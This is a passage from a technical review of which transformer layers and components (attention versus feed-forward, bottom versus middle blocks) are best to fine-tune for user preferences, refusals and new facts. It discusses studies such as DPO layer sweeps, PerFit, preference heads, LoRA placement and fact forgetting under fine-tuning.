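Training the bottom block alone had most of the effect of training the whole model. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives the same figures for the 8B model and adds results for Llama-3.2-3B. On that model, the Arena-Hard score was 9.8% after training only the bottom block, 4.0% after training only the top block and 11.6% after training all blocks.

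These results led Zhu and colleagues to add a new block before the first block and train only the new one. It is a copy of the first block with its attention output matrix and down-projection set to zero, so it adds nothing to the residual stream before training. Training it gave Arena-Hard scores of 24.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 45.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 26.2% and 45.5% for training all the weights. The new block contains both an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and nobody separated their contributions.

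The comparison of top and bottom blocks leaves out the middle of the model. It also uses a single learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which may have suited the top blocks badly. Training only the top block lowered the MT-Bench score by about one point, so it seems to have damaged the model as well as teaching it little. The learning rate can make that much difference. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B at the same rate, the model scored 31.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 45.5% at a tenth of that rate.

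Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) tested the middle layers in *Hierarchical Alignment*. In the 2026 revision, they ran DPO with LoRA adapters on one group of neighbouring layers at a time, using 10,000 of Anthropic's answer pairs. Each group had nine layers in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven in Llama-3.1-8B. They put adapters only on the attention matrices, so every feed-forward weight stayed frozen.

Before training, the DPO loss is $\log 2$, or 0.6931. In Qwen, training layers 0 to 8 lowered the loss on new pairs only to 0.6919, while training layers 13 to 21 lowered it to 0.6753. In Llama, training layers 6 to 16 gave the lowest loss, 0.6559, and the two deepest groups stayed above 0.681. Several overlapping groups near the middle did about as well as the best one, so the results suggest a broad region.

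Even the best group learned little. When $z$, the input to $\sigma$, is small, the loss is about $0.6931 - z/2$, so a loss of 0.6753 means $z \approx 0.036$ if $z$ is the same for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers had grown by only 0.36, compared with 10 in the invented example about inflation. Longer training might favour other layers.

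For a fairer comparison with training at every depth, Chen and colleagues also lowered the rank of the all-layer adapters so that they had as many trainable parameters in total as the adapters in the middle third. Training only the middle third still gave a lower loss, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama. Full-rank adapters in every layer, with about three times as many parameters, did about as well as the best middle groups.

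In another experiment, they trained adapters in all the layers and then kept only those in one third of the model. The table shows how much of the fall in loss remained:

| Adapters kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 15.7% | 49.7% |
| Middle third | 76.5% | 64.5% |
| Top third | 29.1% | 12.7% |

The shares add up to 121% and 127%, which suggests that the effects of the thirds partly overlap. The middle third matters most in both models, but the bottom third is a close second in Llama and last in Qwen.

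The quality of the generated answers did not match the loss well. Both judge models preferred Llama's answers with adapters spread over all the layers to its answers with adapters only in the middle third, although the middle third had the lower loss. Removing the bottom third's adapters from the fully trained Llama lowered the quality of its answers by 0.455 points on a five-point scale, while removing the middle third's had no clear effect. The bottom layers may therefore matter more than the middle ones for the quality of Llama's answers, which is closer to what Zhu and colleagues found.

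For Qwen2.5-14B, however, a judge rated the model with adapters in the middle third of its layers 0.094 points higher than the model with spread-out adapters, and 0.429 points higher than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues left the feed-forward weights unchanged, so training attention alone can evidently improve how well a model fits general preferences. They did not test whether training feed-forward weights would have done better.

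### Why patching and training can point to different layers

A small calculation shows why a good layer to train need not be one where patching finds an effect. Let the residual stream be a single number that starts at 1 and ends as the score for a short answer. Layer 1 adds $a$, layer 2 adds twice the number it receives, and layer 3 adds $b$:

$$\text{score} = 3(1 + a) + b.$$

At first $a$ and $b$ are zero and the score is 3. A developer who wants a score of 6 can raise $a$ to 1 or $b$ to 3. Layer 1 needs the smaller change because layer 2 amplifies what layer 1 adds, so layer 1 is the better one to train when training steps are limited.

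Suppose the developer trains only layer 3 anyway. Copying layer 3's output from the trained model into the original then brings the score to 6, and copying layer 1's output changes nothing. Patching would point to layer 3, although layer 1 would have been easier to train. Patching can also point to layers whose weights never changed, as it did in Zuo and colleagues' experiments.

In a real transformer, an early layer also affects more positions. Attention heads in every later layer can use the bottom block's output at each token of the prompt. The top block's output at a position affects only the prediction of the next token there, because no later layer can move it to other positions. Training the top block therefore cannot change how the rest of the model processes the prompt.

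Early layers also have a disadvantage, because the residual stream there contains little information about the meaning of the whole question. A preference such as "be brief unless the topic is medical" depends on that meaning. Middle layers may be a compromise between having this information and still being able to influence many later layers. None of these studies tested this explanation.

### Shifts for individual users

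In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for individual users' preferences in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B. They used data from LaMP, a benchmark of tasks such as tagging films or writing headlines the way a particular user would. For each user, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of many questions, once with personal information about the user in the prompt and once without, and subtracted one average from the other.

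These differences vary mostly along a few directions. On three tasks, one to four directions explained 80% of the variance, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Explaining 95% took 20 to 203 directions. Much of each difference was also shared across users. Liu and colleagues call the shared part the collective shift and the rest the personalized shift. Part of the collective shift may be unrelated to preferences, because adding any personal text to a prompt makes it longer and changes its form.

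PerFit trains such shifts directly and leaves the model's weights frozen. At chosen layers, it replaces the residual stream $x$ with

$$x + R^\top(Wx + b - Rx),$$

where the rows of $R$ are a few orthogonal directions of length 1. The formula sets the coordinates of $x$ in these directions to $Wx + b$ and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, if $R = (1, 0)$, $W = (0, 0)$ and $b = 3$, then (1, 5) becomes (3, 5). PerFit first learns one such change from all users together and then adds a second one for each user.

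On film tags, accuracy was 46.6% with the shared change alone and 63.0% with both changes. The best competing method, which trains LoRA adapters for each user, reached 60.0%. PerFit was slightly worse than this method at paraphrasing tweets but used 92.3% fewer parameters on average across the six tasks.

When Liu and colleagues changed the stream at only one layer, later layers gave steadily worse results. They contrast this with fact editing, in which researchers have usually changed middle layers, and suggest that PerFit needs early layers because it has to absorb a lot of information about users. A simpler possibility is that more layers can respond to an early shift, as in the calculation above.

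The results do not favour either kind of layer. PerFit adds the shift to the residual stream between blocks, where both the attention and the feed-forward layers that follow can use it. Either kind of layer can also easily produce a low-rank shift, since a rank-1 adapter on an attention output matrix or a feed-forward down-projection can add any single direction.

### Heads that matter for a user's text

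Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, searched for individual attention heads that adapt a model's answers to a user. They used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, in their Instruct versions, and LaMP again. The prompt contains a profile $u$ of the user and a task $x$, and $y^*$ is the text that this user actually wrote. A head's score is the average rise in the loss when the researchers mask the head:

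$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{without } h}(x, u, y^*) - L(x, u, y^*)\big],$$

where $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token. If masking a head raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.05, its score is 0.05. The heads with the highest scores are the preference heads.

To strengthen a preference, Zhang and colleagues run the model with and without these heads and exaggerate the difference. If $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are the token scores with and without the heads, they use

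$$(1 + \gamma)\,\ell - \gamma\,\ell'.$$

Suppose "dude" scores 2 with the heads and 1 without them, while "sir" scores 2.5 both times. With $\gamma = 1$, the new scores are 3 for "dude" and 2.5 for "sir", so "dude" now ranks higher.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with three other methods that contrast two sets of predictions. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the user's own text, for the best of the three and for steering with preference heads:

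| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 17.7, 17.9 | 16.4, 16.3 | 13.6, 15.4 |
| Titles of scholarly papers | 40.1, 32.4 | 43.1, 40.7 | 43.8, 39.8 |
| Tweets | 33.7, 33.9 | 35.9, 35.3 | 34.1, 34.4 |

The claim that steering gives consistent gains is too strong. Steering helped clearly in one of nine cases, and on scholarly titles it did worse than all three alternatives in every model. It did better on some classification tasks. For film tags, it raised Qwen2's accuracy to 39.0%, compared with 24.1% for the best alternative, but Llama's accuracy was slightly lower than with the best alternative. In a human evaluation of 100 headlines, annotators judged the steered version a better fit for the user's profile in 40% of cases and the version from one of the alternatives a better fit in 34%, a difference that could easily be chance.

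Replacing the preference heads with randomly chosen ones made the results worse, so the scoring identifies heads that matter. But a head that helps predict text in general also gets a high score. Subtracting each head's effect on text unrelated to the user would identify personalization heads more reliably. The sets of top heads hardly overlapped between users. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different users depend on different heads, though noisy scores would also produce little overlap.

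A more basic problem with the experiment is that the prompt contains the preference. Only attention layers can move information from the profile to the position where the model writes its answer, so some heads were bound to affect that answer. The experiment doesn't show where training would store a preference that the prompt doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues also did not mask feed-forward units, and even in their setting, a feed-forward layer might turn the fact that a user writes casually into a higher score for "dude".

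### Choosing between sooner and later rewards

One study did compare attention and feed-forward layers, but for a very different kind of preference. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The choice was the model's own, and nobody had trained the model on the answers a particular person wanted.

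Three methods located the preference in layers 17 to 35: probes, gradients that estimate each component's influence, and patching activations between prompts with different time horizons. That range covers about half of the model's 36 layers, so the methods agree only on a broad region. Patching on 71 pairs of prompts ranked the attention layer of block 24 first, followed by the feed-forward layers of blocks 35 and 31 and the attention layer of block 21.

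An attention layer had the largest single effect, but two of the top four components were feed-forward layers. Block 35 is the last in the model, so the output of its feed-forward layer feeds directly into the scores for the answer. The ranking is consistent with attention gathering the time horizon and the options, and later feed-forward layers helping to turn them into a choice.

As in the work on facts, the layer where a preference was easiest to detect was not the best place to change it. A linear probe predicted the model's choice most accurately at layer 26 (99.2%). Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted the choices by adding a multiple of a learned direction to the residual stream, which worked best at layers 19 to 22 and had a sharply smaller effect from layer 23. At layer 22, the strongest setting that didn't reduce text quality multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

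The identified region isn't specific to time. Probes in many of the same layers could also predict how reliable a chain of reasoning was, with over 95% accuracy. The model's preference was also inconsistent. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, the model chose about half the time to take money that would arrive only after ten years, and its choice depended on which option came first. The components may therefore process deadlines and the order of options as much as anything that could be called a preference.

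### What could explain the disagreements

| Study | Kind of preference | Model | Method | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Helpful and harmless answers | Llama-3.2-1B | Copying hidden states from the Instruct version | Layer 8 of 0 to 15 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Helpful, honest and harmless answers | Llama-3.1-8B | DPO on all weights of a few blocks | Bottom blocks, with the middle untested |
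| Chen and colleagues | Helpful and harmless answers | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | DPO on attention adapters in a group of layers | Middle layers, judged by the loss |
| Liu and colleagues | Tastes and style of individual users | Llama 2 7B | Training shifts in the residual stream | A few directions, best changed in early layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tastes and style of individual users | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B | Masking attention heads | A few heads, mostly different for each user |
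| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | The model's choice between sooner and later rewards | Qwen3-4B | Probes, gradients, patching and steering | Layers 17 to 35, with attention in block 24 first |

The two DPO studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both trained Llama-3.1-8B and found the top layers the least useful. Zhu and colleagues did not train the middle layers, so their results cannot show that the bottom layers are better than the middle ones. The blocks they trained included feed-forward weights, while Chen and colleagues trained only attention. If the bottom feed-forward layers are especially useful for DPO, training only attention would miss this, and a higher group of layers would appear best.

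Chaudhury locates preference effects in the middle layers, as do Chen and colleagues, but their agreement only weakly supports either finding because they measured different things in different models. The advantages of early layers in PerFit and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments are easier to relate to each other, because in both cases many frozen layers could build on an early change.

The kind of preference may also matter. PERSA, which trained only the top four blocks, imitated a professor's style about as well as adapters in every block did, which seems to conflict with the poor results for the top blocks in Llama-3.1-8B. Style depends partly on choosing between words with similar meanings, which a late layer could influence directly, while a more helpful answer may require reading the question differently from the start. But PERSA also differs from the Llama experiment in its training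 method, data and use of adapters. Isolating the effect of the kind of preference would require training the same blocks of one model on style and, separately, on helpfulness.

Because depth has such a large effect, a fair comparison of feed-forward and attention training has to use the same blocks for both. Otherwise, training feed-forward weights near the bottom could beat training attention near the top because of depth alone.

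## Training only feed-forward or only attention weights: results and side effects

Besides using the same blocks, a fair comparison of feed-forward-only and attention-only training should give both about the same number of trainable parameters. With LoRA, this number depends on the rank $r$ and on each matrix's rows plus columns. One block of Llama-3.1-8B needs:

| Matrix | Rows plus columns | Adapter parameters |
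|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 + 4,096 | 8,192r |
| Key | 4,096 + 1,024 | 5,120r |
| Value | 4,096 + 1,024 | 5,120r |
| Attention output | 4,096 + 4,096 | 8,192r |
| **Attention, total** | | **26,624r** |
| Gate | 4,096 + 14,336 | 18,432r |
| Up-projection | 4,096 + 14,336 | 18,432r |
| Down-projection | 14,336 + 4,096 | 18,432r |
| **Feed-forward, total** | | **55,296r** |

At equal rank, the feed-forward adapters have 55,296 / 26,624 ≈ 2.1 times as many parameters as the attention adapters. Attention adapters need rank 33 (878,592 parameters) to roughly match feed-forward adapters of rank 16 (884,736). But the higher rank gives attention an advantage, because it lets training change each matrix in more directions. A better result from the feed-forward layers is therefore most convincing when parameters are matched, and a better result from attention is most convincing at equal rank. The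 learning rate also needs separate tuning for each placement, since a rate that suits one may not suit the other.

### Instructions, reasoning and mathematics

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), a report on when LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning, meets most of these conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) did clearly worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion), even though the researchers tuned the learning rate for each. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones didn't help further. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block has many alternative feed-forward layers and uses only a few for each token.

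The main supervised experiments used examples of following instructions and of step-by-step reasoning. Attention-only training also did worse on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where correct answers were rewarded. The supervised experiments measured loss, which is lower when the model better predicts text like its training data. Chen and colleagues' DPO experiments showed that a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers.

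A developer of PEFT, an open-source library for adapters, tried to reproduce the result. According to the change log in SemanticDiff's *Method comparison*, feed-forward adapters of rank 10 did better than adapters of rank 32 on the query and value matrices, which had about as many parameters and reached a test accuracy of 48.2%. This is a weaker test of attention because it left out the attention output matrix, which carried many of the newly learned facts in Nief and colleagues' experiments.

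Thinking Machines suggest an explanation that has nothing to do with facts. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to the trainable weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes token $j$ more probable changes the log-probability of token $i$ by about

$$\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j = \eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)_{\text{attention}} + \eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)_{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

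The dot product is a sum over weights, so layers with more weights usually contribute more to it. If attention contributes 0.2 and the feed-forward layers 0.8, training only the feed-forward layers keeps 80% of the effect of full fine-tuning, and training only attention keeps 20%. Attention-only training could make up for this with a learning rate five times as high if the split were the same for every pair of tokens. If the split varies, no single learning rate can make up for it, and a model with only its attention weights trained will generalise from one example to another differently than a fully fine-tuned one.

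If this explanation is right, feed-forward-only training works well because it resembles full fine-tuning. It should then work for preferences too, regardless of where the model stores them.

Limited capacity for new information is a less likely explanation, at least in reinforcement learning. The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total, while even rank-1 attention adapters in Llama-3.1-8B have 26,624 × 32 = 851,968 parameters. A preference label also provides at most one bit, so the labels for 10,000 pairs provide at most 10,000 bits. DPO can also learn from the wording of the answers, but preference training probably doesn't need much capacity in either kind of layer.

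### Memorising facts and documents

If feed-forward layers are the natural place for facts, adapters there should have their clearest advantage on memorisation tasks. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters in Llama-3.1-8B on invented phone-book entries and on false facts from CounterFact. In every setting they tested, feed-forward adapters gave better recall than attention adapters of the same rank.

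Part of this advantage may be due to size. Back and colleagues also found that recall improves with rank, so more than twice as many parameters should help on their own. Comparing attention adapters of rank 32 with feed-forward adapters of rank 16 would have been nearly fair, but the researchers based their conclusion on equal ranks. Some of the low-rank adapters restricted to certain layers also failed to train reliably, which is why the main experiments put adapters everywhere.

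Here too, depth affected recall, which was generally higher with adapters in the first 16 layers than in the last 16. On CounterFact, adapters in the first 16 layers sometimes gave higher recall than adapters in all 32.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, stored whole documents (20 stories and 20 patient records) in adapters for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each document, the model wrote questions and answers, and the researchers trained an adapter on them, normally in the feed-forward layers. They then asked the model other questions about the document without showing it. The adapter raised ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.13 on the stories and by 0.15 to 0.21 on the patient records.

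In a test of adapter placement, feed-forward-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 higher than attention-only ones and about the same as adapters on all the matrices. If the total gain was similar in that test, the attention adapters must also have stored a good part of the documents.

The form of the training data mattered at least as much as the placement of the adapters. Without the document in the prompt, adapters trained on questions and answers scored 0.19 to 0.26, while adapters trained on the document's plain text scored barely higher than using no adapter. Turning a user's history into questions and answers may therefore help a model remember it more than choosing the right layers would.

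### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal is a way of answering, so it is closer to a preference than a fact such as a phone number is. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on refusals makes such models safer but worse at reasoning. Training only rank-1 adapters in the feed-forward layers made the models about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability. This held for distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

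The researchers compared adapter placements in the 14B model by saving it after each of ten training epochs and plotting safety against reasoning. Adding attention adapters made little difference. Among the feed-forward matrices, adapting only the up-projection gave the best combinations of safety and reasoning, and on coding tasks it did even better than adapting all three. Adapting only the gate was worse, and adapting only the down-projection was noticeably worse. The three single-matrix adapters have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them.

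The down-projection was the worst choice for refusals, which fits the hypothesis that preference training mostly changes when a model uses what it has stored, because the down-projection holds the value vectors and the up-projection only affects how strongly units fire. *How LoRA Remembers?*, a 2026 study of exact memorisation, adapted only the down-projection in a test with long texts, a natural choice if that matrix holds the content.

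A rank-1 adapter is also more flexible on the up-projection. On the down-projection, it can only add more or less of one fixed direction. If the up-projection changes from $W_{\text{up}}$ to $W_{\text{up}} + ba^\top$, the layer's output changes by

$$(a \cdot x)\; W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot b\right],$$

which depends on which gates are open. Take two hidden units with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let $b = (1, -1)$ and $a \cdot x = 1$. If the SiLU outputs are 2 and 0, the adapter adds (2, 0) to the residual stream. If they are 0 and 2, it adds (0, −2). A single adapter can thus have different effects on a harmful request and on a coding question.

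Neither explanation accounts for the gate, which also determines how strongly units fire and lets a rank-1 adapter act differently on different inputs. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave open why the up-projection works best. They did not test attention-only adapters, so training a few attention parameters might have taught the model to refuse just as well.

Their theory of why small adapters do so little damage doesn't favour either kind of layer. It considers a single matrix that already performs a base task, such as reasoning, and then has to learn a second task. The two tasks are assumed to depend on unrelated directions in the input. If the second task needs rank $r_0$ and the adapter has rank $r \ge r_0$, the extra loss on the base task is at most about

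$$C\,\frac{r - r_0}{D},$$

where $C$ is the typical size of the loss after forgetting the base task completely, and $D$ is roughly the number of directions that the base task uses. With a rank of 4 where 1 would do, and 100 such directions, the model loses at most about 3% of $C$. The formula applies equally to an attention matrix and a feed-forward one.

It also predicts that adapters do more damage when the ability they need to preserve is simpler. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning, though the model was also much smaller. People often adapt instruction-following models to preferences, so the good results for reasoning models may not carry over to preference training.

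### Hybrid models

Attention did better in a study of hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, put rank-16 adapters in different parts of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. They trained each version on 2,000 examples of school mathematics, code or conversation. These are the maths scores, on GSM8K:

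| Model and adapters | Adapter parameters | After maths training | After conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, none | – | 29.7% (untrained) | 29.7% (untrained) |
| Attention | 1.08 million | 39.8% | 25.8% |
| Feed-forward | 5.31 million | 38.3% | 14.5% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, none | – | 38.3% (untrained) | 38.3% (untrained) |
| Attention | 2.21 million | 55.5% | 48.4% |
| Feed-forward | 5.31 million | 50.8% | 46.9% |

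After maths training, attention adapters scored higher than feed-forward adapters despite having fewer parameters, so adapter size cannot explain their lead. But the lead is small, at two to four questions in Qwen on a test of between 128 and 256. The researchers ran each experiment once, with one learning rate for all placements.

The gap in Qwen after conversation training is larger. Training the feed-forward layers halved the maths score, while training attention lowered it by about four points. Smaller adapters may simply have changed the model less. After training on code, the order in Qwen was reversed, and training the feed-forward layers scored higher (20.3%) than training attention (18.4%).

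In Qwen, maths training raised the score when it used only attention adapters or only feed-forward adapters, but lowered it to 14.8% when it used both. This result is hard to explain. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the two sets of adapters worked against each other while the recurrent layers stayed frozen. They rule out a failed training run because scores on other tests remained normal. A model this small may also have begun to write its answers in a format that the scoring did not recognise.

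In the Qwen hybrid, only 6 of the 24 layers have ordinary attention, which makes up 4.4% of all the parameters. Attention carries some of the information between positions, and the recurrent layers carry most of the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention carries all of it, so the results from the hybrids are weak evidence about that model.

### New facts in, old facts out

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured what each placement learns and what it makes a model forget. They used questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and first tested which answers Qwen 2.5-1.5B already knew. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly under every one of several prompts, and as unknown if it never did. Then they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and kept another set of known facts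 out of training to see whether the model would still answer them correctly:

| Trained weights | Facts in training | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | Known and new | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | Known and new | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | Known and new | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All | Known only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

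Training only the feed-forward weights gave nearly the same results as training all the weights, both in what the model learned and in what it forgot. Training only the attention weights taught the model to answer in the right format but hardly any new facts. The researchers report the same trends for Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Learning the new facts caused the model to forget old ones, and attention-only training avoided this because the model did not learn the new facts. The last row of the table shows that training all the weights also protects old knowledge if the data contain no new facts, and even keeps slightly more of it (95.8% compared with 93.1%). The timing of the forgetting supports the same explanation. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the format and its accuracy on held-out facts rose to 93%. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points only afterwards, as it learned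 the new facts.

The experiment doesn't show that feed-forward training is more harmful than attention-only training when both succeed equally well. Attention-only training might cause just as much forgetting if it continued until the model knew 94% of the new facts.

It's also unclear why attention learned so few facts. If each new fact has one of 8,000 possible answers, the set contains at most 8,000 × log₂ 8,000 ≈ 104,000 bits, and the attention layers have many times that many weights. Nichani and colleagues proved that attention can store facts, and the document adapters of Zuo, Wang and colleagues seem to have done so in practice. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning rate for every placement, so attention might have learned more with a higher rate or longer training.

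### Instruction tuning with attention alone

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which facts occur only incidentally. They had a judge model rate the answers (AlpacaEval) and tested known facts again:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Known facts held out, at the end | Drop from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
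| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| All weights | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |

Attention-only training gained 8.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.7 for standard training, and the model kept more facts. Factual scores rose after attention-only training and self-distillation, probably because the model got better at answering in the expected form.

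This is the closest of these experiments to adapting a model to general preferences, and training attention alone produced most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues' DPO experiments, which also left the feed-forward weights frozen, are consistent with this. But Kaplan and colleagues report no feed-forward-only result for Alpaca, so it is unclear whether training only those layers would have matched the 50.5%. The AlpacaEval scores are also from the fourth epoch and the factual scores from the end of training, so the table doesn't show the trade-off for any single version of the model.

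### Why one new fact can damage another

In the ROME example, the change for one key spread to other keys in proportion to their overlap. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning does the same. They taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never dropped by more than 4 points.

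They also tried names in which they had replaced one or two parts with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. After training on 10,000 facts, forgetting followed the same order:

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Drop on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
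| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Parts of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A model that had run out of room for facts should forget roughly the same amount with identifiers as with lifelike names, so interference between similar facts is a better explanation.

The researchers describe this with a linear memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, each possible answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, and a matrix $W$ gives the answer the score $u_y \cdot Wk_x$. A small training step on a new subject $j$ with the answer $a$ adds

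$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_j^\top,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to the answers. For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ then changes by

$$u_y \cdot \Delta W k_h = \eta\;\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\big)\,(k_j \cdot k_h).$$

Suppose all keys have length 1, and the model's score for "Milan is in Italy" is 1 point higher than for "Milan is in Greece". Suppose also that training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2 points relative to Italy's. If the overlap between the two places' keys is 0.71, Greece gains 1.42 points for Milan and overtakes Italy. If the overlap is 0.45, Greece gains 0.9 points and Italy stays just ahead.

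When the model is trained on many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel, so the total disturbance grows roughly with the square root of the number of facts. A hundred times as many facts cause about ten times the disturbance. Facts that the model was confident about last longest, because it takes a larger disturbance to make a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

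The matrix $W$ represents the behaviour of the whole network, not a feed-forward layer. By this account, any training that adds new facts to a memory can damage the old facts stored there, whichever weights hold the memory.

The formula also suggests why a preference for brief answers might do little harm to facts. Such a preference applies to nearly every question, so its keys overlap with those of almost every fact. But the model's answer about Milan changes only if training raises Greece's score enough relative to Italy's. If training mainly makes the model more likely to end its answer early, both scores change by about the same amount and Italy stays ahead. Learning the answer format from known facts had a similarly mild effect. Training on a fact about one user is riskier, because the model may apply it to people with similar names or descriptions.

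### Limiting changes in the output

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts with much less forgetting, and without freezing any layers. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy, the teacher. They then continued training with the usual loss plus a penalty for giving different token probabilities from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}\big).$$

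The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, with a gap of less than 1.5 points.

Limits on the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. The researchers tried penalties for moving the weights away from their earlier values, stronger weight decay, and LoRA at several ranks. These gave held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. A small change in the weights can be enough to make the model rank Greece above Italy. A penalty on the output increases when the answer changes in this way, while a penalty on the weights depends only on how far they moved.

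LoRA failed here but succeeded in the refusal experiments, where the task was different. Thousands of unrelated facts need changes in many directions, whereas a single direction may be enough for refusal.

DPO's comparison with a reference model is a related safeguard, but it covers only the answers in the preference pairs, so it may do little to protect a fact that none of them mentions. Adding self-distillation to DPO would be a natural next step, though its slight improvement over standard training on Alpaca came from supervised examples.

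### Two opposite recipes

Kaplan and colleagues cite the same key-value paper as MiLP, which puts a user's history into feed-forward adapters, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If feed-forward layers store facts, that is equally a reason to train them to add facts and a reason to freeze them to protect existing ones. The choice depends on whether the model has to learn the preference as a fact.

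A user's diet, job or past purchases are new facts to the model, so feed-forward-only training makes sense for them. Attention-only training might teach almost none of them, since it taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B only 1% of new facts. Feed-forward-only training is likely to damage some similar facts, but self-distillation can reduce the damage.

A model usually already has the knowledge it needs to be brief or polite, or to favor worked examples. Freezing the feed-forward layers is then reasonable if the training answers contain facts the model shouldn't learn, such as errors or private details. Freezing them may lower quality somewhat, as with the 3.3-point drop on AlpacaEval. If the answers contain only facts the model already knows, there is less reason to freeze anything, because training all the weights on such data hardly harmed the model's knowledge of other facts.

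Comparisons between answers are harder to classify. The preferred answer may be clearer but also contain a fact the model hasn't learned, and DPO would then reinforce both. Alpaca has a similar mixture, so Kaplan and colleagues used another model to flag the examples that contained facts, then tested which of those facts the model had already learned. A developer could do the same with preference pairs before deciding which weights to freeze.

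None of the comparisons in this section used preference pairs or a single user's data, so applying either training method to such data is an extrapolation. The comparisons in which feed-forward-only training did better than attention-only training covered instructions, reasoning, mathematics, phone numbers, false facts and documents. The refusal experiments tested feed-forward-only training but not attention-only training.

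Many users have preferences of both kinds. For example, someone may be vegetarian and want short answers. A developer could put the diet in the prompt and train the model only to be brief, so the weights don't have to store a new fact. But Huang and colleagues found that models tend to lose track of such information in long conversations.
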